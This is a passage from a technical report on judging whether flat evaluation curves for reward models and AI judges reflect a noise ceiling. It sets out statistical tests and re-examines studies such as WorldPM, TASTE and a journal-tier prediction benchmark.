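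This test does not work for correlations with average ratings. Extra raters make the averages less noisy, which raises every model's correlation by the same factor. With twenty ratings per photograph, the correlation for the street-safety classifier that Parkinson and colleagues tested should rise from 0.26 to about 0.31, but the ceiling would also rise, to 0.87, so the classifier would still be at about 36% of the ceiling.

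The evaluator should add votes to a random sample of pairs. If new votes go only to pairs the model got wrong, the model's score can only rise, because every changed label counts in its favour. The new raters should come from the same population and see the same instructions as the original raters.

If a dataset already has several votes per pair, evaluators can score a model on one randomly chosen vote and then on the majority, without recruiting anyone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) identifies public datasets that would allow this, including MultiPref (about 8,000 usable pairs), HelpSteer2 (about 9,000) and HelpSteer3 (about 20,000).

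### 4. Look for a predictor that beats the plateau

No predictor with the same input can have an expected score above the ceiling. If any predictor reliably beats the plateau on the same labels, the plateau was below the ceiling. This test works even with one vote per pair. Good predictors to try are a model trained on votes from the same source as the test labels, a model with a different design, and an average of several models.

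Duan found a better predictor of this kind among models that other groups had already trained. For one base model, the improvements from a single existing training run correlated at 0.52 with those from a new run, while the combined signals available before training correlated at 0.33. For the other base model, the figures were 0.34 and 0.17. Duan calls the existing runs "an achievable lower bound on the ceiling".

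If no candidate beats the plateau, the evaluator's search may have been too limited. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses economic theories that predict about as well as flexible machine-learning algorithms. Because the algorithms might predict better with more data, the paper suggests varying how much they receive. If a candidate's score is still rising as its training set grows, its failure to beat the plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling.

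A candidate can also win unfairly if it had access to the test labels or to extra input, such as the rater's identity. It may also win by luck. If twenty predictors were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the best score on 500 pairs would be, on average, almost four points above that predictor's true accuracy. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the winner on half the pairs and measuring its score on the other half.

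### 5. Train on simulated votes with a known ceiling

With real votes, nobody knows the true ceiling. Simulated votes make it possible to check whether a training method could reach a ceiling of that kind:

1. Treat the scores from a strong reward model as the true quality of each answer.
2. Convert the difference between two scores, Δ, into a vote probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Choose β so that simulated raters agree as often as real ones.
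3. Draw as many votes per pair as the real dataset has.
4. Train the usual model on these votes, with the usual settings and number of pairs.
5. Compare its accuracy on simulated test votes with the ceiling calculated from the known values of p.

Sun and colleagues generated training labels with a rule like the one in step 2. If β is 0, every vote is a coin toss. As β grows, errors become rarer and happen mainly on pairs of similar quality.

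If the trained model falls short of the known ceiling, the method cannot extract all the signal from that many noisy votes, and it probably can't with real votes either. Aouad and colleagues suspect that when votes are noisy, models need more comparisons before the errors average out. If the trained model reaches the ceiling, neither noise nor a shortage of data is likely to explain the real plateau.

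The level of noise has to be realistic. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) generated artificial versions of image datasets. They could adjust how hard the images were to classify and calculate the lowest possible error exactly. With 60,000 training images, neural networks came close to that minimum on the easy versions, but the gap grew on the harder ones.

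Their results also show why a simulated ceiling shouldn't be treated as the real one. The lowest possible error on their artificial version of CIFAR-10 was 2.46%, but a classifier had already reached 0.3% on the real photographs. Failing this test is also stronger evidence than passing it, because simulated preferences may be unusually easy to learn. They come from a model that resembles the one being trained, whereas people may care about qualities that neither model can detect.

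Another check is to train on completely random votes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), this lowered a reward model's accuracy from 84.3% to 53.2% on RewardBench and left it at 45.2% on RM-Bench. Both scores are close to chance, as they should be. A much higher score would mean the model's accuracy came from something other than the training votes.

### 6. Compare the loss with the spread of votes

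A model that has learned the true vote probabilities should also reach the log-loss floor, which is 0.456 for single votes in the toy benchmark.

A calibrated model may still have failed to learn some preferences. Suppose Model X gives the popular item a probability of 0.95 on the clear pairs and 0.5 on all the others. It is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.495, which is above the floor, because it has not learned the moderate preferences. An overconfident model also has a loss above the floor. To tell these problems apart, the evaluator can rescale the model's probabilities using separate data. If the loss then falls to the floor, the model was only overconfident.

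Estimating the floor from a few votes makes it too low. With five votes per pair, the entropy of the vote shares in the toy benchmark would average about 0.35 instead of 0.456, so a perfect model would seem to have room to improve. Squared error avoids this bias. If a model gives the first item a probability of r, the expected squared difference between r and a single vote, coded as 0 or 1, is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

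The first term averages exactly (1 − A)/2, where A is pairwise agreement. Researchers can estimate A without bias from only two votes per pair. In the toy benchmark, this average, the floor, is 0.15, and Model X's squared error is 0.169. The difference, 0.019, is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the true vote probabilities.

*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting. Its ranking of ten models depended on which of three annotators supplied the labels, so it reports both agreement with the majority and calibration against all the votes. With three votes per scenario, each vote share is a very rough estimate of p, so the calibration is informative only as an average over many scenarios.

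### 7. Check that the test could have detected a gain

A flat curve means little if the benchmark is too small to detect the expected gain. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy a measured on n pairs is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 92 pairs and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is ±10 percentage points. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within one point takes about 8,000 pairs.

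Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because some of the luck affects both of them equally. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives formulas for the number of items this requires. When there are only two options and two models choose differently, exactly one of them matches the label. The noise therefore depends on d, the share of pairs on which the models choose differently, and the evaluator can measure d before collecting any votes. To detect a gain of δ four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

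n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

| True gain | Models differ on 10% of pairs | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |

With 92 pairs and models that differ on 20% of them, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect is about 13 points.

In 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a method that treats the two scores as unrelated typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as this paired method. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that adjusts the output of standard sample-size calculators for pairing, which in one example gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

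The formula assumes independent pairs, but pairs often share a prompt. If each prompt supplies six pairs and the results within a prompt correlate at 0.2, the evaluator needs twice as many pairs. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small for the test to resolve reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

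Adding more pairs also doesn't remove randomness in the models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in language models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and recommends averaging over repeated answers to each question. For reward models, evaluators need several training runs at each size to tell a real slope from differences between runs.

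As Kotawala stresses, failing to detect a gap between two models doesn't show that they are equal. To support a claim that scores have plateaued, the evaluator should decide in advance what gain would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes it. If a model ten times larger scores 0.2 points higher, with a margin of error of 0.4, a one-point gain is unlikely. If the margin is three points, the same result is compatible with a useful gain or a loss.

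## Published flat curves examined against their ceilings

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 report scores that barely rose with larger models, newer models or more reasoning. Only two measured how often people agree on the labels the models had to predict. Without that measurement, the other tests in the previous section can often still show whether there was more to learn.

### Fifteen million forum votes

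For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on far more comparisons than paid raters could supply. The comparisons came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users vote answers up or down. They paired answers to the same question that had different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra vote, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 72B) on these pairs, using each pair only once, and tracked the models' log loss on three kinds of test.

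In the adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but contains an error or misses the point. Loss on these tests fell as a power law at every model size. The objective tests cover subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is known to be correct. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of them, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six.

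On the three subjective tests, by contrast, loss soon levelled off or began to rise at every model size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B model. The tests' labels are the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, expert ratings from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness from the RMB benchmark.

Disagreement among raters could explain the levelling off but not a sustained rise. Wang and colleagues report no noise ceiling for any of the three tests. They could not have calculated one from the Chatbot Arena data, which have one vote per pair. A ceiling for the RMB labels would depend on how consistently GPT-4 repeats its judgments.

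As evidence of noisy labels, they show three Chatbot Arena votes that look mistaken or uninformative. In one, the visitor preferred a false proof to a correct one. Three chosen examples can't show how common such votes are, and such votes don't necessarily lower the noise ceiling. If most visitors would fall for the false proof, their votes are predictable, and a model that notices the error will get the pair wrong.

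### What style control does

Wang and colleagues suspected that their models and the subjective tests disagreed about style. To check, they replaced the difference between two answers' rewards, D, with a weighted sum:

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

The four Z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in number of lists, headings and bold passages. A regression fits the weights α and β to minimize log loss on the test's own labels. Suppose a model rates the shorter answer slightly higher, with αD = 0.5. That gives the shorter answer a probability of 0.62. If voters prefer longer answers and the style terms add up to −0.8, R is −0.3 and the probability drops to 0.43. For the version without style control, Wang and colleagues set every β to zero but still fitted α.

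Style control made little difference on HelpSteer2. On the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments it made a large difference, which grew with model size and training data, apparently because the models relied less and less on length. Early in training, they were right on 82% of the forum pairs where users had preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those where users had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about level on the first group and rose on the second. A model that doesn't favor long answers will do worse on a test whose voters do. HelpSteer2 also includes ratings of how wordy each answer is, and loss on those ratings rose during training.

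With style control, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on GPT-4's judgments. More training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because fitting α corrects a model that is uniformly too confident.

R is itself a predictor, although people usually treat style control as a correction to the test. It uses only the two answers, whose words and headings anyone can count. The regression did see the test votes, but five weights fitted to thousands of votes are unlikely to overfit much. If R predicts the votes clearly better than the reward model alone, the reward model had not reached the limit of what can be predicted from the answers. The plateau on the Chatbot Arena votes was therefore below the ceiling even before anyone fine-tuned the models.

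### Fine-tuning past the plateau

Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three smaller preference datasets. For comparison, they also fine-tuned copies without the forum training. The table below shows accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes. It uses the scores without style control, from an appendix, because the style-controlled scores in the paper's main tables are higher.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no forum training | 7B, forum training | 72B, no forum training | 72B, forum training |
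|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 62.1% | 63.8% | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 60.9% | 61.6% | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.6% | 68.3% |

The closest published figure for the plateau is 63.1%, from a 7B model trained on two million forum pairs. Fine-tuning on RLHFlow raised the 7B model's score by 2.9 points to 66.0%, and both scores have a margin of error under one point. (The style-controlled score of 66.8% would overstate the gain, at 3.7 points.) The 72B model reached 68.3%. Its plateau was probably not far above 63%, since the two sizes did about equally well on the subjective tests. The Skywork reward models described earlier have since reached 70.6% on the same votes, so the forum-trained models levelled off at least seven points below the ceiling.

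Fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 barely changed the 7B model's score, and UltraFeedback left it slightly below the plateau. Most of the gain from RLHFlow did not depend on forum training, which added only 0.5 points for the 7B model and 0.7 for the 72B. Forum training added more when fine-tuning data were scarce, up to 3.3 points for the 72B model with HelpSteer2. The paper reports relative increases, so it lists that gain as 5.32%.

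The forum data look like the main cause of the plateau. Wang and colleagues trained 7B models on different selections of StackExchange pairs, such as only mathematics, only programming, only pairs with narrow vote margins, or only pairs with wide ones. All scored between 62.3% and 63.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes. Every model had the same starting point and learned from the same community of voters, which could explain the similar scores without a noise ceiling.

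Noise in the forum votes explains little of the flat curve. Wang and colleagues removed training pairs on which a stronger reward model, Athene-70B, disagreed with the votes. That raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 63.7%, while Athene-70B scored 66.4%.

Another experiment suggests that progress depended on how the answers were judged. The 72B model chose the best of 256 chatbot answers to each prompt, and two benchmarks with AI judges scored its choices. AlpacaEval asks the judge for the best output from a human perspective, and results on it peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. Arena-Hard tells the judge to value concise answers, and results on it kept improving until about 10 million. This fits well with Wang and colleagues' interpretation that the models were learning preferences that some subjective tests don't reflect. However, they have tested this interpretation only for style,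 and their data don't show which other differences matter.

### Three sizes of model on the designer dataset

The designer dataset does allow an estimate of the ceiling. Its paper, *TASTE*, tested six vision-language models as judges, along with three image-scoring models. Each judge saw the design brief and two images and had to pick the one that most of the five designers preferred. Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% with 4 billion parameters, 53.9% with 8 billion and 53.6% with 32 billion. All nine systems scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, which the paper describes as an accuracy ceiling that does not depend on the type of model.

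The curve flattens well below its noise ceiling. A perfect model would match the five-designer majority on about 76% of pairs, or between 70% and 81% allowing for uncertainty about how opinion varies. The largest Qwen model therefore has a normalised score of about 0.14, and at most 0.18 if the ceiling is 70%.

The flat line is fairly well established. With 4,320 pairs, the 0.6-point difference between the smallest and largest Qwen models has a margin of error of one or two points, so a true gain of five points is very unlikely.

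One image scorer, LAION-Aesthetic-V2, matched the designers only 41.1% of the time on whether the requested text appeared correctly. Luck or disagreement among designers is unlikely to explain a result that far below 50%. The scorer receives the image but not the brief, so it has no information about which words should appear.

### Position bias and perception

The judges saw each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders. If a judge picked the same image both times, the paper marked the choice right or wrong. If it picked the same position both times, such as whichever image came first, the paper counted half a point. Overall accuracy is therefore

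accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.5

where s is the share of pairs with a consistent choice and a is the accuracy on those pairs.

| Qwen3-VL size | Consistent choices (s) | Accuracy on those pairs (a) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 22.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 32.1% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| 32 billion | 53.7% | 56.7% | 53.6% |

Larger models chose by position less often, but they were less accurate on the pairs where they chose consistently. Across all six judges, the rank correlation between position bias and this accuracy was 0.94. The paper describes this as a trade-off between bias and perception whose effects cancel. It suggests that the better judges can identify what designers like but lose accuracy because they tend to choose by position.

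This reading is doubtful because the accuracies in the third column come from different sets of pairs. A judge strongly biased toward the first image will choose the second only when it looks much better, so its consistent choices are probably on easy pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model chose consistently on more than twice as many pairs as the smallest model. If it was also 63% accurate on the smallest model's consistent pairs, it was right on only about 52% of the additional ones. Scaling would then have replaced positional choices with choices barely better than chance, and removing the remaining bias would not raise overall accuracy to 60%.

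A better check is to record the probability a judge assigns to each image and average it over both orders. This would detect a weak preference for one image even when position bias determines the final answer. The paper recorded only the final answers.

### Training on the designers' votes

The paper also reports results for a small network trained on the designers' own votes. Its inputs were descriptions of the brief and images from a frozen 2-billion-parameter encoder. Versions that scored each image separately reached about 58.3% at best, and changing their width or other settings made almost no difference. A version that processed both images together reached 61.1%.

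That is about seven points above the best untrained system, with an encoder half the size of the smallest Qwen judge. The designers' votes therefore contained learnable information that the off-the-shelf judges did not capture. Some of that information may be specific to this dataset, because the same designers and the same four image generators supplied all the examples. The network could have improved by learning which generator's style these designers liked.

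The paper attributes the 58.3% plateau to scoring each image separately, because separate scores can't represent every comparison. But that matters only when a prompt's majority votes form a cycle, as they did on about 12% of prompts. With four images, reversing one of the six pairs removes the cycle. Separate scoring can therefore account for at most about two percentage points of the gap between 58% and 76%.

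Breaking the scores down by vote margin makes them easier to interpret. The first column of figures comes from the distribution fitted earlier to the designers' votes.

| Vote | Perfect model | Separate scores | Images compared together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 83% | 56% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 63% | 56% | 60% |
| All | 76% | 58% | 61% |

The better network got 35% of the unanimous pairs wrong, so it had failed to learn much of what the designers agreed on.

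The network's 60% on three–two votes is surprisingly high. Given its accuracy on the clearer pairs, it should get only about 54% of the close ones right, which would lower its overall score to 58%. Its apparent advantage over separate scores comes mostly from these close votes. Part of that advantage may be luck, especially since the researchers compared several designs on the same validation data. Testing the network on new votes would show whether it is.

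The dataset may be too small. It contains 21,600 individual votes, some of which had to be kept for validation. When the researchers also adjusted the encoder during training, accuracy fell to 52.8%. Plotting accuracy against the number of training votes would show whether more data would help.

### Nineteen models and 92 pairs of safety proposals

Scores on the safety-proposal benchmark appear to plateau over time. In the benchmark's paper, *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues tested 19 language models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model received the researchers' scoring guidelines and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Newer models had no clear advantage. The oldest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 56%, and the newest, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%.

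With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, according to the authors' blog post on *TASTE*. The true margin is wider because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. If 19 people each guessed independently on 92 pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and on average the best would get about 60% and the worst about 40%. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points and almost exactly the same range. The headline scores alone are therefore little evidence that any model was better than another, or that the best one was better than chance.

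The researchers' estimated agreement was 77%, 17 points higher than Fable 5's, and the ceiling is probably at least that high. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, their agreement was 83%. The 77% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gap with Fable 5 is probably real.

The size of the gap is less certain. When Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remained. Human agreement on these was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a difference well within the margin of error. Haiku 4.5 fell to 40%, so its respectable overall score had depended on a few frequently repeated proposals.

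Accuracy on uncontested pairs is more direct evidence against a ceiling. On the 63 pairs where most comparisons with other researchers supported the label, Fable 5 was right only 64% of the time and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 only 57%. Disagreement among researchers is a poor explanation for so many errors on pairs where they mostly agreed.

### More reasoning and hidden prompts

Giving Fable 5 more time to reason raised its score from 48% to 60%. In a harder version of the task, where it rated one proposal at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both versions.

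The gain is promising but uncertain. If the extra reasoning changed the model's choice on 30% of pairs, a 12-point gain would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The harder version used the same pairs, so it isn't independent confirmation. Fable 5 also stands out partly because Baig and colleagues tested many models, and one of them was likely to improve by chance.

Hiding the prompts revealed that models often judged a proposal by how well it answered its prompt, a question that might motivate the research. The guidelines had told both the researchers and the models to judge the quality of the idea instead. An AI classifier judged that 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the prompt when both proposals shared one, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

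Baig and colleagues averaged each model's predictions with and without the prompts to get its overall score. The table shows the two separately for the five models they examined most closely.

| Model | Different prompts, shown | Different prompts, hidden | Same prompt, shown | Same prompt, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
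| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 61% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Average | 59% | 59% | 29% | 47% |

On the 18 pairs with the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on average. With the prompt visible, 16 of the 19 models had scored below 50% on these pairs. As with the image scorer, results so far below chance suggest that the models were using a criterion that conflicted with the researchers' preferences.

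Hiding the prompt only brought the average back to about chance, though. It removed a source of error but didn't make the models better at judging the pairs. A 17-point gain on 18 of the 92 pairs also raises the overall score by only about three points. On the 74 pairs with different prompts, hiding the prompts made no difference on average.

Fable 5's 69% on pairs with different prompts is the strongest sign that any model had learned something about the researchers' preferences. Guessing would rarely produce a score that high on 74 pairs. But this is the best result among 19 models, two types of pair and two ways of showing the prompts, so Fable 5 would probably score lower on new pairs.

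Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' other scores and comments. When these were added to the guidelines, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Such examples may raise the ceiling by revealing personal taste, but the models often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which research techniques someone seemed to like.

### Predicting where research gets published

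In the last case, the human judges did worse than a small trained model. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned 120 published management papers into short pitches. Each pitch gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Models and people sorted the pitches into four tiers of quality. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that published the paper, as ranked by management experts on the research team. Each tier had 30 pitches.

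| Who or what made the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Eleven leading language models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the eleven (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Majority of editors and board members (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
| Majority of 174 junior researchers (103 pitches without a tie) | 40.8% |
| Four models fine-tuned on publication records | 55.0–59.2% |

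The eleven untrained models did not differ significantly from one another, so their scores could look like a plateau at 31%. Many of them used only some of the tiers. Six never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its journal tier. The best, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%. This rules out 31% as the ceiling, because a much smaller model did far better with the same pitches as input.

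Gong and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 1,520 pitches from eight social sciences, and it was right on 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) on the same pitches. GPT-5.5 lacked information about how journals in each field select papers, and longer reasoning could not make up for that.

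### Why the editors set no ceiling

The editors and board members agreed with one another barely more often than expected by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.047. If they used the four tiers equally often, two of them would give the same rating about 28.5% of the time, and no model could predict one person's rating with more than about 41% accuracy. If this were the benchmark's ceiling, 59.2% would be impossible.

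The ceiling does not apply because the label is a publication outcome rather than an editor's rating, and the panel members were trying to predict it just as the models were. Their low agreement shows that individual judgments of these pitches are noisy, but it does not measure how predictable the journal's tier is. The panel's 41.6% measures human performance, and even comparing the models with it is slightly uneven because it leaves out 31 tied pitches on which the models still had to answer.

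Nobody knows the true ceiling. A paper's journal depends on its methods and results, which the pitch omits, and on the reviewers it happened to get. To measure the role of luck, researchers would need to know where the same paper would end up if it were submitted again under the same conditions. The best fine-tuned model provides only a lower limit on the ceiling of about 59%, with a margin of error of nine points.

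The results also don't show that the fine-tuned models recognise good research better than editors do. The models were trained on thousands of pitches paired with journal tiers, while the panel members relied on their own experience. A model could do well by learning which topics and theories appear in prestigious management journals. Gong and colleagues describe publication tier as an institutional proxy for evaluation by the field, not as a measure of a paper's true quality.

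### A flat line among the fine-tuned models

Among the fine-tuned models, size mattered in most of the benchmark. In the seven fields with 200 pitches each, Qwen3 averaged 65.0% with 30 billion parameters and 58.1% with 4 billion, a difference unlikely to be due to chance over 1,400 pitches. In management, the scores were flat, at 58.3% for the larger model and 59.2% for the smaller, but a test with only 120 pitches could easily have missed a useful gain.

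Even in management, models with similar scores differed in what they could do. Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, a format the models had not seen in training. GPT-4.1, the least accurate of the four on full pitches, fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model had learned something that carried over to the new format, which its score on the full pitches did not show.
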